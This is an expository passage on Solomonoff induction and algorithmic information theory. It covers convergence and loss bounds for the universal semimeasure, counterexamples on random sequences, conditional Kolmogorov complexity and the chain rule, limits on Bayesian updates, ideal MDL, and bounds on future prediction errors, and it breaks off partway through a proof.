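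−log M(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + K(ν), up to a constant.

On any 1,000 bits of which 750 are ones, the coin hypothesis of the last example has a loss of about 811 bits, so M's loss is at most about 851. This bound holds whether a coin, a person or a deterministic machine produced the bits. If the bits have a pattern that the coin hypothesis does not capture, M's loss may be far smaller.

Sterkenburg thinks the loss bound avoids a philosophical difficulty with the convergence theorem. The theorem covers only data from computable sources, and it is hard to say whether nature is limited to those. The loss bound requires only that the rival predictors be computable, which is plausible for any method that people could develop. It holds for any Bayesian mixture, whose loss exceeds the rival's by at most −log of the rival's weight. Sterkenburg reports that a mixture is not guaranteed to converge to the correct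 bits on every sequence where one of its members does, since for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

A limit on total excess loss allows such behaviour because it bounds only the running sum. M's loss can be lower than ν's at some steps and higher at others forever, as long as the differences keep cancelling.

### No schedule for the errors

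The convergence theorem limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. A 40-bit program can print zeros for longer than the age of the universe and then print a 1. By then M predicts another zero with near certainty, and the resulting error is within the theorem's bound.

M's errors shrink unevenly, even on the sequence 0000…. After n zeros, M's probability for a 1 is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program that prints n zeros and then a 1 needs to contain little besides n. The number 1,048,576 is 2^20, so a program can compute it from the number 20, which takes 11 bits in the simple code from the first section. Most numbers of similar size have no description much shorter than 20 bits. Constants aside, M's probability for a 1 is therefore at least 500 times higher after exactly 1,048,576 zeros than after a typical number of zeros nearby. Kraft's inequality keeps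 the sum of these errors finite, as the theorem requires.

No computable upper bound on the prediction errors can shrink to zero. Such a bound would give a computable lower bound on K(n) that grows without limit, which is ruled out by the same Berry paradox argument that shows K is uncomputable.

Convergence here concerns the difference between M's and μ's probabilities, which can vanish while their ratio grows. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, μ assigns probability 1/(2n³) to a 1 at step n, so with probability about 0.45 no 1 ever appears. On that all-zero sequence, M's probability for a 1 is at least a constant times 1/n², so M overestimates the event by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. The ratio does converge to 1, with μ-probability 1, for the bits that actually occur. That guarantee doesn't cover the bits that don't occur, which matters when a very improbable event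 would be very harmful.

### Random sequences on which M fails

Convergence with μ-probability 1 allows exceptions whose combined probability is zero. To ask which sequences are exceptions, we need a definition of randomness for a single sequence. Under the standard definition, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test. Levin showed that this is equivalent to having a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c·μ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence. The logarithm of the smallest such c is the sequence's randomness deficiency, the number of bits by which M's loss can fall below μ's.

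Along a random sequence, M(x) therefore stays between two fixed multiples of μ(x), but this does not guarantee convergence for every universal semimeasure. A well-known textbook contained a mistaken proof that it does. Hutter asked whether the claim was true in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability* (2003), and he and Muchnik then showed that it is false for some universal semimeasures.

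Their counterexample uses the fair coin. They order all infinite sequences alphabetically, from 000… on the left to 111… on the right, and define a sequence α bit by bit. The nth bit is 0 if M gives the resulting string at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. The chosen string gets at most 2^(−n) either way, because the two candidates together get at most 2^(−n+1), so if the string ending in 0 gets more than half of that, the one ending in 1 gets less. Since this holds for every n, α is random for the fair coin, and the correct probability for each of its bits is 1/2.

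No program computes α, but a program can approximate it from the rising lower bounds on M, and the approximation moves only to the right. We can therefore build a lower semicomputable semimeasure ν that assigns the coin's probability to everything to the left of α and zero to everything to the right. Wherever the next bit of α is 0, a 1 would lead to the right of α, so ν predicts 0 with certainty. The mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M is universal because it still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Wherever α continues with 01, which happens at about a quarter of all positions, this mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 and so gains on the fair coin. Because α is random, the mixture must lose almost all of this gain at the other positions.

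Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture* that no universal mixture converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. A predictor that gives up dominance can converge on all of them. Hutter and Muchnik constructed one, called W, by mixing only the computable measures and certain near-measures, which assign almost all the probability up to some length and none beyond it. W is still lower semicomputable. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists W's rate of convergence as unknown.

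These failures give no practical reason to distrust M on coin tosses, because they occur with probability zero and α is an artificial sequence defined from M itself. But they show that dominance and randomness together do not guarantee convergence, since they allow the ratio M(x)/μ(x) to oscillate forever.

### Sequences that are predictable only in places

A more ordinary difficulty arises when only part of the data follows a rule. For example, every even-numbered bit in a sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, point out that any child would learn to predict the even bits. Likewise, in image classification, the labels may depend on the images in a simple way even if no computable distribution generates the images.

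Neither of the bounds above settles this case. Let k be the length of the program for the hypothesis that the odd bits are fair tosses and the even bits are copies. This hypothesis has a loss of n on 2n bits, so M's loss is at most n + k, up to a constant. If the odd bits are fair tosses, no predictor can average less than one bit of loss on each of them, which leaves an expected loss of at most k bits, up to the same constant, for all the even positions together. But if the odd bits are neither computable nor random, M may lose much less than n bits on them, and the bound then does not rule out unlimited errors on the even bits.

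Lattimore and colleagues proved a convergence result for normalised M, which rescales M's two next-bit probabilities to sum to one. Let f be any computable rule that, given the bits so far, either names the next bit or abstains. If f names a bit infinitely often and is right every time it does, then normalised M's probability for the named bits converges to 1.

The proof compares M with m, the universal semimeasure on finished strings. A machine can run any program, check each bit of its output against f, and halt at the first violation. This turns every program for a rule-breaking continuation into a halting program for a finished string, so M and m give that continuation the same probability up to a constant factor. Changing the last bit of a string also changes m by at most a constant factor, so m gives the correct continuation a similar value. However, m(x)/M(x) tends to zero along every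 infinite sequence, according to an unpublished result that Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky communicated to Lattimore and colleagues. The share of M's probability that goes to the rule-breaking bit therefore tends to zero as well.

Without normalisation the theorem fails, even for the copying rule, because the missing probability need not shrink along the sequence. A simple procedure shows how large it can become. Given a number n, the procedure starts with the empty string and tracks lower bounds on M for the two continuations of the current string. Whenever one of them exceeds 2^(−n), it appends the other bit. Each extension excludes a continuation with probability above 2^(−n), so the procedure can append only finitely many bits. The final string z has two continuations with probability at most 2^(−n) each, yet M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)), since a program needs only n to produce z.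 For n = 100 the simple code takes 15 bits, so M's combined probability for a 0 or a 1 after z is about 2^(−84) at most, up to a constant factor. M assigns almost all the remaining probability to the sequence ending at z.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and double every bit to obtain a sequence that follows the copying rule, but M's probability for the copied bits does not converge to 1. M's probability for the correct bit still stays above a fixed positive number while that for the wrong bit goes to zero, so anyone who bets on the likelier bit eventually gets every copy right. Normalising M also loses little computability, since the predictions are limit computable with or without it.

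The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues ask whether the errors at the predictable positions sum to at most a constant times K(f), and they leave open what happens if the rule is probabilistic. They also suspect that the result fails for rules that abstain by running forever. If the sequence lists which programs halt, such a rule could run each program and predict its entry correctly whenever the program halts.

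### Experts that are sometimes asleep

In learning theory, a sleeping expert is a predictor that makes predictions only at certain times. In *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior*, Chiang and Wyeth (2025) ask how well universal predictors can exploit a group of these experts. Suppose one expert covers the first stretch of the data, another covers the next, and so on. Ideally, the universal predictor's loss would be at most the sum of the experts' losses while awake, plus the bits needed to describe the experts and the changeover times. With three 30-bit experts and 20 bits for the changeover times, the overhead would be 110 bits, up to a constant.

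For M, Chiang and Wyeth prove such a bound when the stretches are independent, meaning that each expert ignores the data before its own stretch. A program can then run the experts in turn, which gives a single hypothesis that M dominates. If an expert uses the earlier data, the program needs that expert's conditional probabilities. It can calculate them if the expert is a computable measure that gives every string positive probability, and the combined predictor is then also a computable measure. The method fails for lower semicomputable experts because their conditional probabilities are ratios, which a program cannot in general approximate from below. The combined predictor may then lie outside the class that M dominates.

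Chiang and Wyeth avoid this by changing the hypothesis class. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same device. With it, one can define hypotheses by their conditional probabilities instead of by the probabilities of whole strings. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) developed the universal mixture over such hypotheses in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, for players that must predict one another. The full bound holds for this mixture on every sequence, with no assumption about what generated the data. Each expert may use the entire past, and the bound extends to infinitely many changeovers if a short program generates their timetable.

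No one has proved that M does worse. Chiang and Wyeth cite the failure on copied bits as a sign that M does worse when there are infinitely many changeovers, but that evidence concerns M without normalisation. Normalised M learns the copying rule, and whether its total loss on the copied bits stays bounded depends on the rate that Lattimore and colleagues left open.

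## Conditional probability and the size of an update

The conditional probabilities that cause trouble for sleeping experts are ratios. After a string x, M gives the continuation y the probability

M(y|x) = M(xy)/M(x),

where xy means x followed by y. The literature also uses a conditional probability that is not a ratio. It supplies x to a self-delimiting machine as an extra input and asks how likely coin tosses are to make the machine print y and halt. This probability is m(y|x), and it measures something different from M(y|x). To find out how far data can raise the probability of a hypothesis, we need to keep the two apart.

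### Observed first or supplied as input

In M(y|x), a hypothesis that gave x a low probability has little influence on the prediction of y. In m(y|x), a program receives x as input, so its weight is not reduced if it could not have predicted x.

Let x be a string of n zeros. The probability that M assigns to a 1 as the next bit shrinks roughly as 2^(−K(n)). But m(1|x), which gives x to the program as input, stays above a fixed positive number for every x, because a program of fixed length can ignore its input and print 1. So m(0|x) never approaches 1, however long the run of zeros. In general, m(y|x) measures how easily y can be described given x, which is not the same as learning from x.

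The input form does better when y repeats x. Let x be a record of 1,000 coin tosses. A short program can copy its input, so the input form gives a second copy of x at least some fixed positive probability. In the observed form, the relevant programs print x and then print it again, and they must contain the point at which the repetition starts. This costs about K(1000) bits, which is at most about 17 plus a constant by the general bound in the first section. A machine with x on its input tape can see where x ends. (Models of agents combine the two forms, with actions as inputs and observations as outputs.)

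The forms also differ in computability. A program can approximate m(y|x) from below by running all programs with x as input and adding up the weights of those that print y. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) gives a written proof that m(y|x) dominates every conditional semimeasure that can be approximated from below, and that −log m(y|x) equals K(y|x) up to a constant. Authors had relied on this conditional coding theorem for decades, but Vitányi knew of no earlier written proof in English.

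M(y|x) is only limit computable, and no program can approach it from below. Leike and Hutter derive this impossibility from the sequence of copied bits on which M fails to converge.

For complete strings, the conditional probability of y given x can also be defined in the textbook way, as m(x,y) divided by the sum of m(x,z) over all z, where m is the universal semimeasure on pairs. Vitányi shows that the coding theorem fails for this definition, because the negative logarithm of the ratio does not equal K(y|x) up to an additive constant. By the chain rule, it equals K(y|x,K(x)) up to an additive constant.

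### The chain rule

For any two strings, up to a constant,

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x*),

where x* is a shortest program for x. In one direction the proof is easy enough for Bédard to set it as an exercise. Write down x*, followed by a shortest program for y given x*. Because x* marks its own end, a fixed routine can run it, keep a record of its bits, and supply them as input to the program that follows. The routine then prints x and y as a pair. So K(x,y) is at most the right-hand side, plus the length of the routine.

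Levin obtains the same inequality from Gács's lemma that K(x,K(x)) equals K(x) up to a constant. The lemma holds because running x*, a shortest program for x, produces x, and counting the program's bits gives K(x). We can therefore describe x and K(x) together in about K(x) bits, and then describe y with both as input.

The other direction does not need the lemma, only the fact that x* supplies both x and K(x). Levin's proof of it is short.

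1. The sum of m(x,y) over all y is a lower semicomputable function of x with a finite total. By dominance, it is at most a constant times m(x), and so at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)).
2. The numbers 2^K(x)·m(x,y), summed over all y, therefore stay below a constant that does not depend on x.
3. Given x and K(x), a program can approximate these numbers from below. If someone supplies a wrong value for K(x), the program stops raising its approximations before their sum passes the constant. With the right value it never has to stop.
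4. Since m(y|x*) dominates everything that a program can approximate in this way, it is at least a constant times 2^K(x)·m(x,y). Taking logarithms gives K(y|x*) ≤ K(x,y) − K(x), up to a constant.

Step 2 of the proof requires K(x) as the scaling factor. A program given only x can compute upper bounds on K(x), but it can never determine whether the latest bound is exact.

The textbook ratio now has a simple description. The sum of m(x,z) over all z equals m(x) up to a constant factor, because the sum includes the pair with an empty second string. The ratio is therefore 2^(−K(y|x*)) up to a constant factor, which is the input form with x* as the input instead of x. (This last step combines dominance with Vitányi's calculation; he states only that the ratio fails to match K(y|x).)

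### The cost of using x instead of x*

Given x, a machine needs only the number K(x) to compute x*. So K(y|x) exceeds K(y|x*) by at most K(K(x)|x), the length of the shortest program that computes K(x) from x, plus a constant. If x has n bits, K(x) is at most n + 2 log n + c, so about log n bits are enough to specify it. For a string of a million bits, that is about 20 bits.

No better general bound is possible. Bauwens and Shen (2012) proved in *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* that for every n, some n-bit string x has K(K(x)|x) ≥ log n − c. Gács's original 1974 result, for plain complexity, was weaker by log log n.

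The error can wipe out most of the shared information between two strings. Let k = K(x). By Gács's lemma, K(x,k) equals K(x), so

I(x:k) = K(x) + K(k) − K(x,k) = K(k), up to a constant.

A string x therefore shares with its own complexity k all the information that k contains. But most of this shared information can disappear if we measure it as K(k) − K(k|x), with x itself as the input. For the strings that Bauwens and Shen construct, K(k|x) is at least log n − c, while K(k) is at most about log n + 2 log log n. For a string of a million bits, ignoring constants, the symmetric measure gives at least 20 shared bits, while K(k) − K(k|x) gives at most about 9. *Algorithmic Statistics* calls a related consequence of the lemma counterintuitive, since no program can compute k from x in general.

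The distinction matters for Bayes' rule too. *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* derives m(x|y) = m(x)·m(y|x)/m(y), supposedly up to a constant factor. With x and y themselves as inputs, this is too strong. If y is the number k from the example, the two sides can differ by a factor that grows almost in proportion to n. The version with shortest programs is correct:

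m(y)·m(x|y*) = m(x,y) = m(x)·m(y|x*), up to constant factors.

### Shared information as a ratio of probabilities

Now let x be the data and h a hypothesis written as a string. Applying the coding theorem to x, to h and to the pair gives

m(x,h) / (m(x)·m(h)) = 2^I(x:h), up to a constant factor,

because the exponent on the left is K(x) + K(h) − K(x,h).

Levin treats the ratio as a test of independence. The product m(x)·m(h) is the probability that two separate runs of the machine, each with its own coin tosses, print x and h. Every string is typical of m, so if the pair is atypical of the product, x and h must be related. In Levin's terms, I(x:h) is the pair's randomness deficiency for the product distribution, a "deficiency of independence". It cannot fall more than a constant below zero, because m dominates the product.

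On average, I(x:h) is close to Claude Shannon's mutual information, which applies to random variables instead of individual strings. Gács shows that if a computable distribution p generates the pairs, the average of I(x:h) differs from Shannon's mutual information by an error that depends only on K(p). From the inequalities in his proof, the error is at most 2K(p) bits, up to a constant.

The identity describes a Bayesian update if m(x,h) is the joint prior for data x and hypotheses h. The prior probability of h is then m(h), up to a constant factor, and its posterior probability after x is m(x,h)/m(x). The update factor, the posterior divided by the prior, is 2^I(x:h), so ten shared bits make h about a thousand times more probable.

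However, this prior treats h as just another string that occurs with x. A hypothesis in the ordinary sense assigns its own probabilities to the data, and Bayes' rule should use those probabilities.

### The limit on an update

Let h be a program that computes a probability distribution μ_h on finite strings. Up to a constant factor, m is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which include every such distribution. If h has weight w in the mixture, its posterior probability given x is w·μ_h(x)/m(x), so its update factor is μ_h(x)/m(x). The following bound is derived from the results above rather than quoted from the literature.

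Consider the function q(x,h) = m(h)·μ_h(x), the probability of drawing h from m and then drawing x from μ_h. Its values sum to at most one, and a program can approximate them from below. (For a string h that does not compute a distribution, we can use Vitányi's procedure, which runs h anyway and ignores any step that would push the total above one.) By dominance, m(x,h) is at least a constant times m(h)·μ_h(x). Dividing both sides by m(x)·m(h) and applying the identity gives

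μ_h(x)/m(x) ≤ C·2^I(x:h),

where C does not depend on x or h. Data can therefore multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most two for every bit that they share with it, apart from a constant factor.

The coding theorem and the chain rule also tell us how close the update comes to this limit. Up to a constant,

log(μ_h(x)/m(x)) = I(x:h) − d, where d = −log μ_h(x) − K(x|h*).

The number d is the randomness deficiency of x for μ_h when the machine has h* as input. Epstein (2013), in *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms*, calls a string typical of a distribution when its deficiency is low. Each bit of deficiency halves the update factor, so the factor is close to its limit when x is typical of μ_h.

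If μ_h generates the data, a large deficiency is unlikely. The expected value of 2^d under μ_h is the sum of 2^(−K(x|h*)) over all x, which is at most one by Kraft's inequality. The probability that d reaches k is therefore at most 2^(−k). For example, the true hypothesis falls ten or more bits short of its limit in at most about one case in 1,000.

I(x:h) is at most the smaller of K(x) and K(h), up to a constant. A program that prints x with certainty reaches the limit K(x). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives the posterior probability of such a program p as 2^(−length of p)/m(x). This is its prior weight multiplied by 1/m(x), and 1/m(x) is about 2^K(x). The limit K(h) holds because probabilities cannot exceed one, so the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of 2^(−K(h)) can increase by a factor of at most 2^K(h).

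Since μ_h is computable but m can be approximated only from below, a program can approximate the update factor only from above. It can discover that h has lost support, but no general procedure can certify that h has gained support. Epstein states the corresponding result for randomness tests, which is that the reciprocal of the update factor, m(x)/μ_h(x), is up to a constant factor the largest test for μ_h that a program can approximate from below.

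### The length term for sequences

For sequences, μ_h(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. These probabilities sum to one over the strings of each length, so their sum over all lengths is infinite and q needs an extra weight. If n is the length of x, the function m(h)·m(n)·μ_h(x) has a finite sum. A machine that prints x and halts also produces an output that begins with x, so M(x) is at least a constant times m(x). Repeating the derivation then gives

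μ_h(x)/M(x) ≤ C·2^(I(x:h) + K(n)).

The extra term K(n) is at most about log n + 2 log log n, which is 17 bits for a thousand observations and 29 for a million. The derivation does not show that any data require the full K(n) bits. The term can't add much to the update for a hypothesis h with a short program, because dominance separately keeps the update factor below 2^K(h), up to a constant factor.

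The logarithm of μ_h(x)/M(x) is also the number of bits by which M's loss on x exceeds that of h, which learning theorists call regret. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a bound on regret for Solomonoff induction on a machine with access to all the information that its user already has. In their summary, the regret against any predictor is at most the algorithmic information that the predictor shares with the data, the extent to which it "knew the answer" in advance. The bound on updates concerns the same ratio, so a predictor can beat M by many bits only if the data strongly support it as a hypothesis.

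### A true hypothesis of 30 bits

In this case and the next two, the machine is given the length of the data, which removes the length term. The figures leave out constants.

Suppose a fixed generator turns each 30-bit seed into an infinite sequence, and each possible 30-bit string begins exactly one of these sequences. Let the data come from a typical seed h, so that K(h) is about 30. If the seeds are the only hypotheses and all have equal weight, each of the first 30 bits of data rules out half of the remaining seeds.

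| Bits seen | I(x:h) | Update factor | Probability of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | about 1 in a billion |
| 10 | 10 | 2^10 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 20 | 2^20 | about 1 in a thousand |
| 30 | 30 | 2^30 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2^30 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 30 | 2^30 | 1 |

M includes other hypotheses, such as the fair coin, but for a typical seed they change the update factors by only a constant factor. The gain stops near 2^30 because further data add no information about the seed.

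Further data still count against particular rivals. The true seed gives the first 1,000 bits probability 1, and the fair coin gives them 2^(−1000), so the ratio between the two is 2^1000 and doubles with each new bit. A ratio between two hypotheses can grow without limit, but the update factor is bounded because it compares h with the whole mixture, which includes h.

A hypothesis that involves chance approaches the same limit more slowly. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin whose bias takes 30 bits to specify. The extra term in Hutter's analysis of smooth densities suggests that n tosses reveal about ½ log n bits of the bias. After a million tosses, the data and the true bias share about 10 bits, and the hypothesis has become about a thousand times more probable. Approaching 30 bits would take about 2^60 tosses, or a billion billion.

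### A fair coin and biased data

Let h be the hypothesis that the data are tosses of a fair coin. Its program is very short, so I(x:h) is at most a small constant for any data x. Observations therefore cannot make h much more probable than it was at the start, but they can remove almost all of its probability.

A record of 1,000 tosses with 750 ones has probability 2^(−1000) under the fair coin and about 2^(−811) under a coin that lands 1 three times in four. Since m(x) is at least a constant times the second probability, the fair coin's update factor is at most about 2^(−189), or roughly 10^(−57). The previous section's bound holds here, but it permits a factor near 1 and so is too loose to explain the loss. The loss comes from the deficiency d, which is at least about 189 bits because the record has a description about that much shorter than expected from a fair coin.

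### Certain of the opposite

In the last case, x is again a record of 1,000 fair tosses, and h assigns probability 1 to the bitwise complement of x, which swaps every 0 and 1. Describing h takes about 1,000 bits. A short program recovers x from h, so describing both also takes about 1,000 bits, and I(x:h) is about 1,000. But h assigns x probability zero, so the posterior probability of h given x is also zero.

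The table compares h with three other hypotheses that contain the same 1,000 bits. Two of them assign probability 0.9 to the value they predict for each bit.

| Hypothesis | I(x:h) | Deficiency d | Update factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain of x | 1,000 | 0 | 2^1000 |
| 0.9 for each bit of x | 1,000 | 152 | 2^848 |
| 0.9 for each bit of the complement | 1,000 | 3,322 | 2^(−2322) |
| certain of the complement | 1,000 | infinite | 0 |

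Shared information measures how much the text of a hypothesis helps us describe the data, whether the hypothesis predicts those data or rules them out. Vitányi's counterexample to the coding theorem for conditional events relies on a similar mismatch between description length and probability. If an event B excludes x, the conditional probability of x is zero, but K(x|B) is finite.

A hypothesis must therefore share k bits with x, up to a constant, to gain k bits of support from it. Sharing these bits is not sufficient, because the hypothesis must also give x a probability close to the highest that its information allows. Separately, the laws of information conservation restrict how the hypothesis and x can come to share bits.

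### Choosing by two-part description length

Statisticians often select the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data in two parts, one for the hypothesis and one for the data with the hypothesis's help. This is the principle of minimum description length. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, study an ideal version that minimises K(h) + K(x|h). If we use h* in place of h, the chain rule applies exactly, and up to a constant

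K(h) + K(x|h*) = K(x,h) = K(x) + K(h|x*).

K(x) is the same for every hypothesis. Minimising the two-part length therefore amounts to minimising K(h|x*), which means choosing a hypothesis that is easy to compute from a shortest description of the data. (Vitányi and Li do not put it this way; it follows from the chain rule.)

Many bad hypotheses meet that standard. Vitányi and Li point out two that always reach the minimum if the class contains them: a trivial hypothesis with almost no content, and one that assigns probability 1 to exactly the observed data. The hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to the complement of the data also reaches it, because a short program can compute the complement from x*. The criterion ranks this hypothesis equal to the best, although the first bit of the data refutes it.

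Vitányi and Li give an example with only two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it is biased. They assume that the biased coin produces a run of n zeros with probability 1. After such a run, Bayes' rule overwhelmingly favours the biased coin. But the ideal two-part length is the same for both hypotheses, since each is short and a program that prints n zeros needs about log n bits with either one as input. Vitányi and Li call this tie intuitively incorrect.

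The problem is the term K(x|h*), which is smaller whenever a program can use h in any way to shorten its description of x. If we replace it with −log μ_h(x), which depends only on the probability h assigns to x, the sum to minimise becomes K(h) − log μ_h(x). The hypothesis that minimises this sum has the highest posterior probability under a prior of 2^(−K(h)). The two criteria differ by the deficiency d.

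Vitányi and Li's "Fundamental Inequality" gives conditions under which Bayesian hypothesis selection and ideal MDL agree. If x is random for μ_h and h is random for the prior P, then −log μ_h(x) − log P(h) is at most K(x|h) + K(h), and falls short of that sum by at most K(μ_h) + K(P). The universal prior m always satisfies the condition on h, because every string is typical of m, but the condition on x remains. Restricting ideal MDL to hypotheses for which the data are typical rules out the fair coin after a long run of zeros, as well as the hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to the complement of the data.

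Typical data do not rule out a hypothesis that just encodes them. For the 1,000 tosses with 750 ones, the hypothesis that the coin lands 1 three times in four has a short program and a loss of about 811 bits. The hypothesis that predicts this exact record with certainty has no loss, but for a typical record of this kind its program takes about 811 bits. The two posterior probabilities are therefore similar up to a modest factor, even though the data have multiplied the second hypothesis's probability by roughly 2^800 and the first's by at most a constant. A hypothesis with a small enough prior can still be poor after an enormous update in its favour.

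Vitányi and Li break such ties by choosing the least complex hypothesis. When the hypotheses are finite sets of strings, this gives what Kolmogorov called a minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest set S containing x for which K(S) + log |S| equals K(x) up to a constant, where |S| is the number of strings in S. In the example, S can be the set of all 1,000-bit strings with 750 ones. A few bits describe this set, which captures the coin's bias, and about 806 more identify the record within it by specifying the accidental order of the tosses.

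The best single hypothesis may not give the best prediction. Vitányi and Li consider two hypotheses about a coin. The first has posterior probability 2/3 and gives heads a probability of 1/3, while the second has posterior probability 1/3 and gives heads a probability of 2/3. A Bayesian mixture averages over both and gives heads a probability of 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, rather than the 1/3 given by the more probable hypothesis alone.

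## What past observations do to future errors

Before any data arrive, K(μ) limits the total error of M's predictions relative to the true source μ. A forecaster who has seen a string x cares only about future errors, and x may contain most of the information about μ. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, asked whether K(μ|x) then replaces K(μ) in the bound.

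M's loss on a continuation y of x exceeds μ's by log(μ(y|x)/M(y|x)) bits. If this excess is at most B for every y, the proof of Solomonoff's theorem also applies to the bits after x, and the expected sum of squared errors on those bits is at most (ln 2 / 2)·B.

In one of their examples, every observation is the same 512 by 512 pixel picture, with 24 bits of colour per pixel. If the picture has no pattern, K(μ) is about 6.3 million bits, and the bound from time zero allows errors on that scale. But anyone who had seen the picture two or three times would expect it again. Given the first picture, a program of constant length describes the whole sequence, so a bound of K(μ|x) would allow only a constant number of errors.

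A coding argument suggests that this works for every source, but doesn't prove it. We can describe x with a shortest program, then μ given x in K(μ|x) bits, and then y with a code that spends −log μ(y|x) bits on it. If −log M were equal to K, comparing this total with K(xy) would give the desired bound. However, the two agree only up to a term that can grow with the logarithm of the string's length, and a bound on all future errors can't include a term that grows with y.

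### The cost of knowing where x ends

Chernov and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on y, at the price of an extra term. If x has l bits, then up to a constant

log(μ(y|x)/M(y|x)) ≤ K(μ|x) + K(l).

For each l, the proof constructs a semimeasure that gives the first l bits, x, the same probability as M does, then switches to a mixture in which each hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν|x)). A program for this semimeasure needs only the number l, so M is at least about 2^(−K(l)) times as large, where K(l) is the number of bits needed to specify when to switch.

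We cannot drop this term. Let μ be the source that prints l zeros and then ones forever, and let x be the l zeros. A program that receives x can count its bits to find l, so K(μ|x) is at most a constant. But M's probability for a 1 after l zeros is about 2^(−K(l)), so M's log loss on the next bit is about K(l) bits, which is about 20 bits or more for a typical l near a million.

μ predicts the zeros with certainty, so they are not misleading here. The problem arises because K(μ|x) takes x as a finished input, whose length carries information. In sequence prediction, the observed sequence grows one symbol at a time, and nothing marks the millionth zero as the last.

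K(l) also tends to grow as the past gets longer, although more data should make prediction easier. This growth matters most when feedback is sparse. Suppose the forecaster of the repeated picture never sees it and learns only whether each guess was right. In the worst case, it must try almost every possible picture, which takes about 2^K(μ) guesses. In such problems the bound is exponential in the complexity, so adding log l bits multiplies the bound by l.

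### Misleading observations

Some past observations make M's predictions worse. Let μ be a fair coin, and suppose the first l tosses are all 0. As before, M then gives a 1 on the next toss a probability of only about 2^(−K(l)), although the coin produces it half the time. The expected loss on that toss alone is K(l)/2 bits, up to a constant. K(μ) is a small constant for the fair coin, so it no longer bounds the future loss once we fix this past.

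Chernov and colleagues show that every computable source μ that gives all strings positive probability has such a sequence. At each step, they append a bit whose opposite has a probability above 0.48 under μ. The sequence is computable, so M learns to predict it, and M's predictions move away from μ's. After any l bits of this sequence, M's expected loss on the next bit is at least K(l)/3, up to a constant.

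Solomonoff's theorem survives because it averages over all possible pasts, and μ makes the misleading ones rare. Chernov and Hutter, in *Complexity Monotone in Conditions and Future Prediction Errors*, call their effect "disinformation". They measure it by the randomness deficiency

δ(x) = log(M(x)/μ(x)).

δ is minus the logarithm of μ's update factor. It is positive when x has made μ less probable and negative when x has made it more probable. Unlike δ, the deficiency d of the previous section is defined using a machine that is also given a shortest program for the hypothesis. Large values of δ are rare, as they are for d, because the μ-probability that δ ever reaches k is at most 2^(−k).

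Bayes' rule gives a simple bound on future loss. After x, the source μ has a posterior weight of 2^(−K(μ) − δ(x)), and dominance with this weight gives

log(μ(y|x)/M(y|x)) ≤ K(μ) + δ(x), up to a constant.

The right-hand side is close to K(μ|x*) for typical data, apart from the length term of the previous section, but it can be far too large for misleading data. After 1,000 zeros from a fair coin, for example, it is about 1,000 bits. But M also contains the hypothesis that the first 1,000 bits are zeros and the rest are fair tosses, which takes at most about 17 bits plus a constant to describe, so M's future loss cannot exceed that amount.

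A theorem that Chernov and colleagues trace to Andrej Muchnik and Alexander Shen makes this reduction general by replacing K(μ) + δ(x) with K(μ) + K(⌈δ(x)⌉), where ⌈δ(x)⌉ is δ(x) rounded up to an integer. A large deficiency then adds only about as many bits as it takes to write the number down. The remaining task is to replace K(μ) with a term that reflects the information x contains about μ.

### A conditional complexity that can only fall

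K(μ|x) is unsuitable because the program can use the position where x ends as extra information. Chernov and colleagues therefore define a complexity that rules this out. Their machine reads the program from one tape and the data from another. Neither tape has an end marker, so the machine must decide how far to read on each. The monotone conditional complexity K_*(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that makes this machine print a description of μ after reading some initial part of x, possibly all of it.

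Extending x cannot raise K_*(μ|x), since a program that stops reading x at a certain bit still stops there when more bits follow. *Stopping time complexity and monotone-conditional complexity* (Shen, 2017) illustrates the idea with directions for leaving a long road. "The Nth exit" takes about log N bits to specify, while "the first exit after the bridge" takes a constant number.

If x consists only of zeros, no symbol in it marks a position, so K_*(μ|x) equals K(μ) up to a constant, whatever the length of x. This removes the problem with the source that prints l zeros and then ones. If x is n zeros followed by a 1, a program of constant length can count the zeros before the first 1, so K_*(n|x) is constant.

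In general, K_*(μ|x) lies between K(μ|x) and K(μ), up to constants. It is also at most K(μ|first i bits of x) + K(i) for every i up to l, because a program can specify where to stop reading.

### The theorem and its proof

For every computable measure μ and all strings x and y, up to a constant,

log(μ(y|x)/M(y|x)) ≤ K_*(μ|x) + K(⌈δ(x)⌉).

*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) stated this theorem but omitted the proof of its main claim. The 2007 paper supplies that proof, first proving the version with K(μ) and then improving it.

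1. Fix a number k and collect all strings z for which M(z) is more than 2^k·μ(z). M's values for non-overlapping strings sum to at most one, so the μ-probability of ever reaching one of the collected strings is at most 2^(−k).
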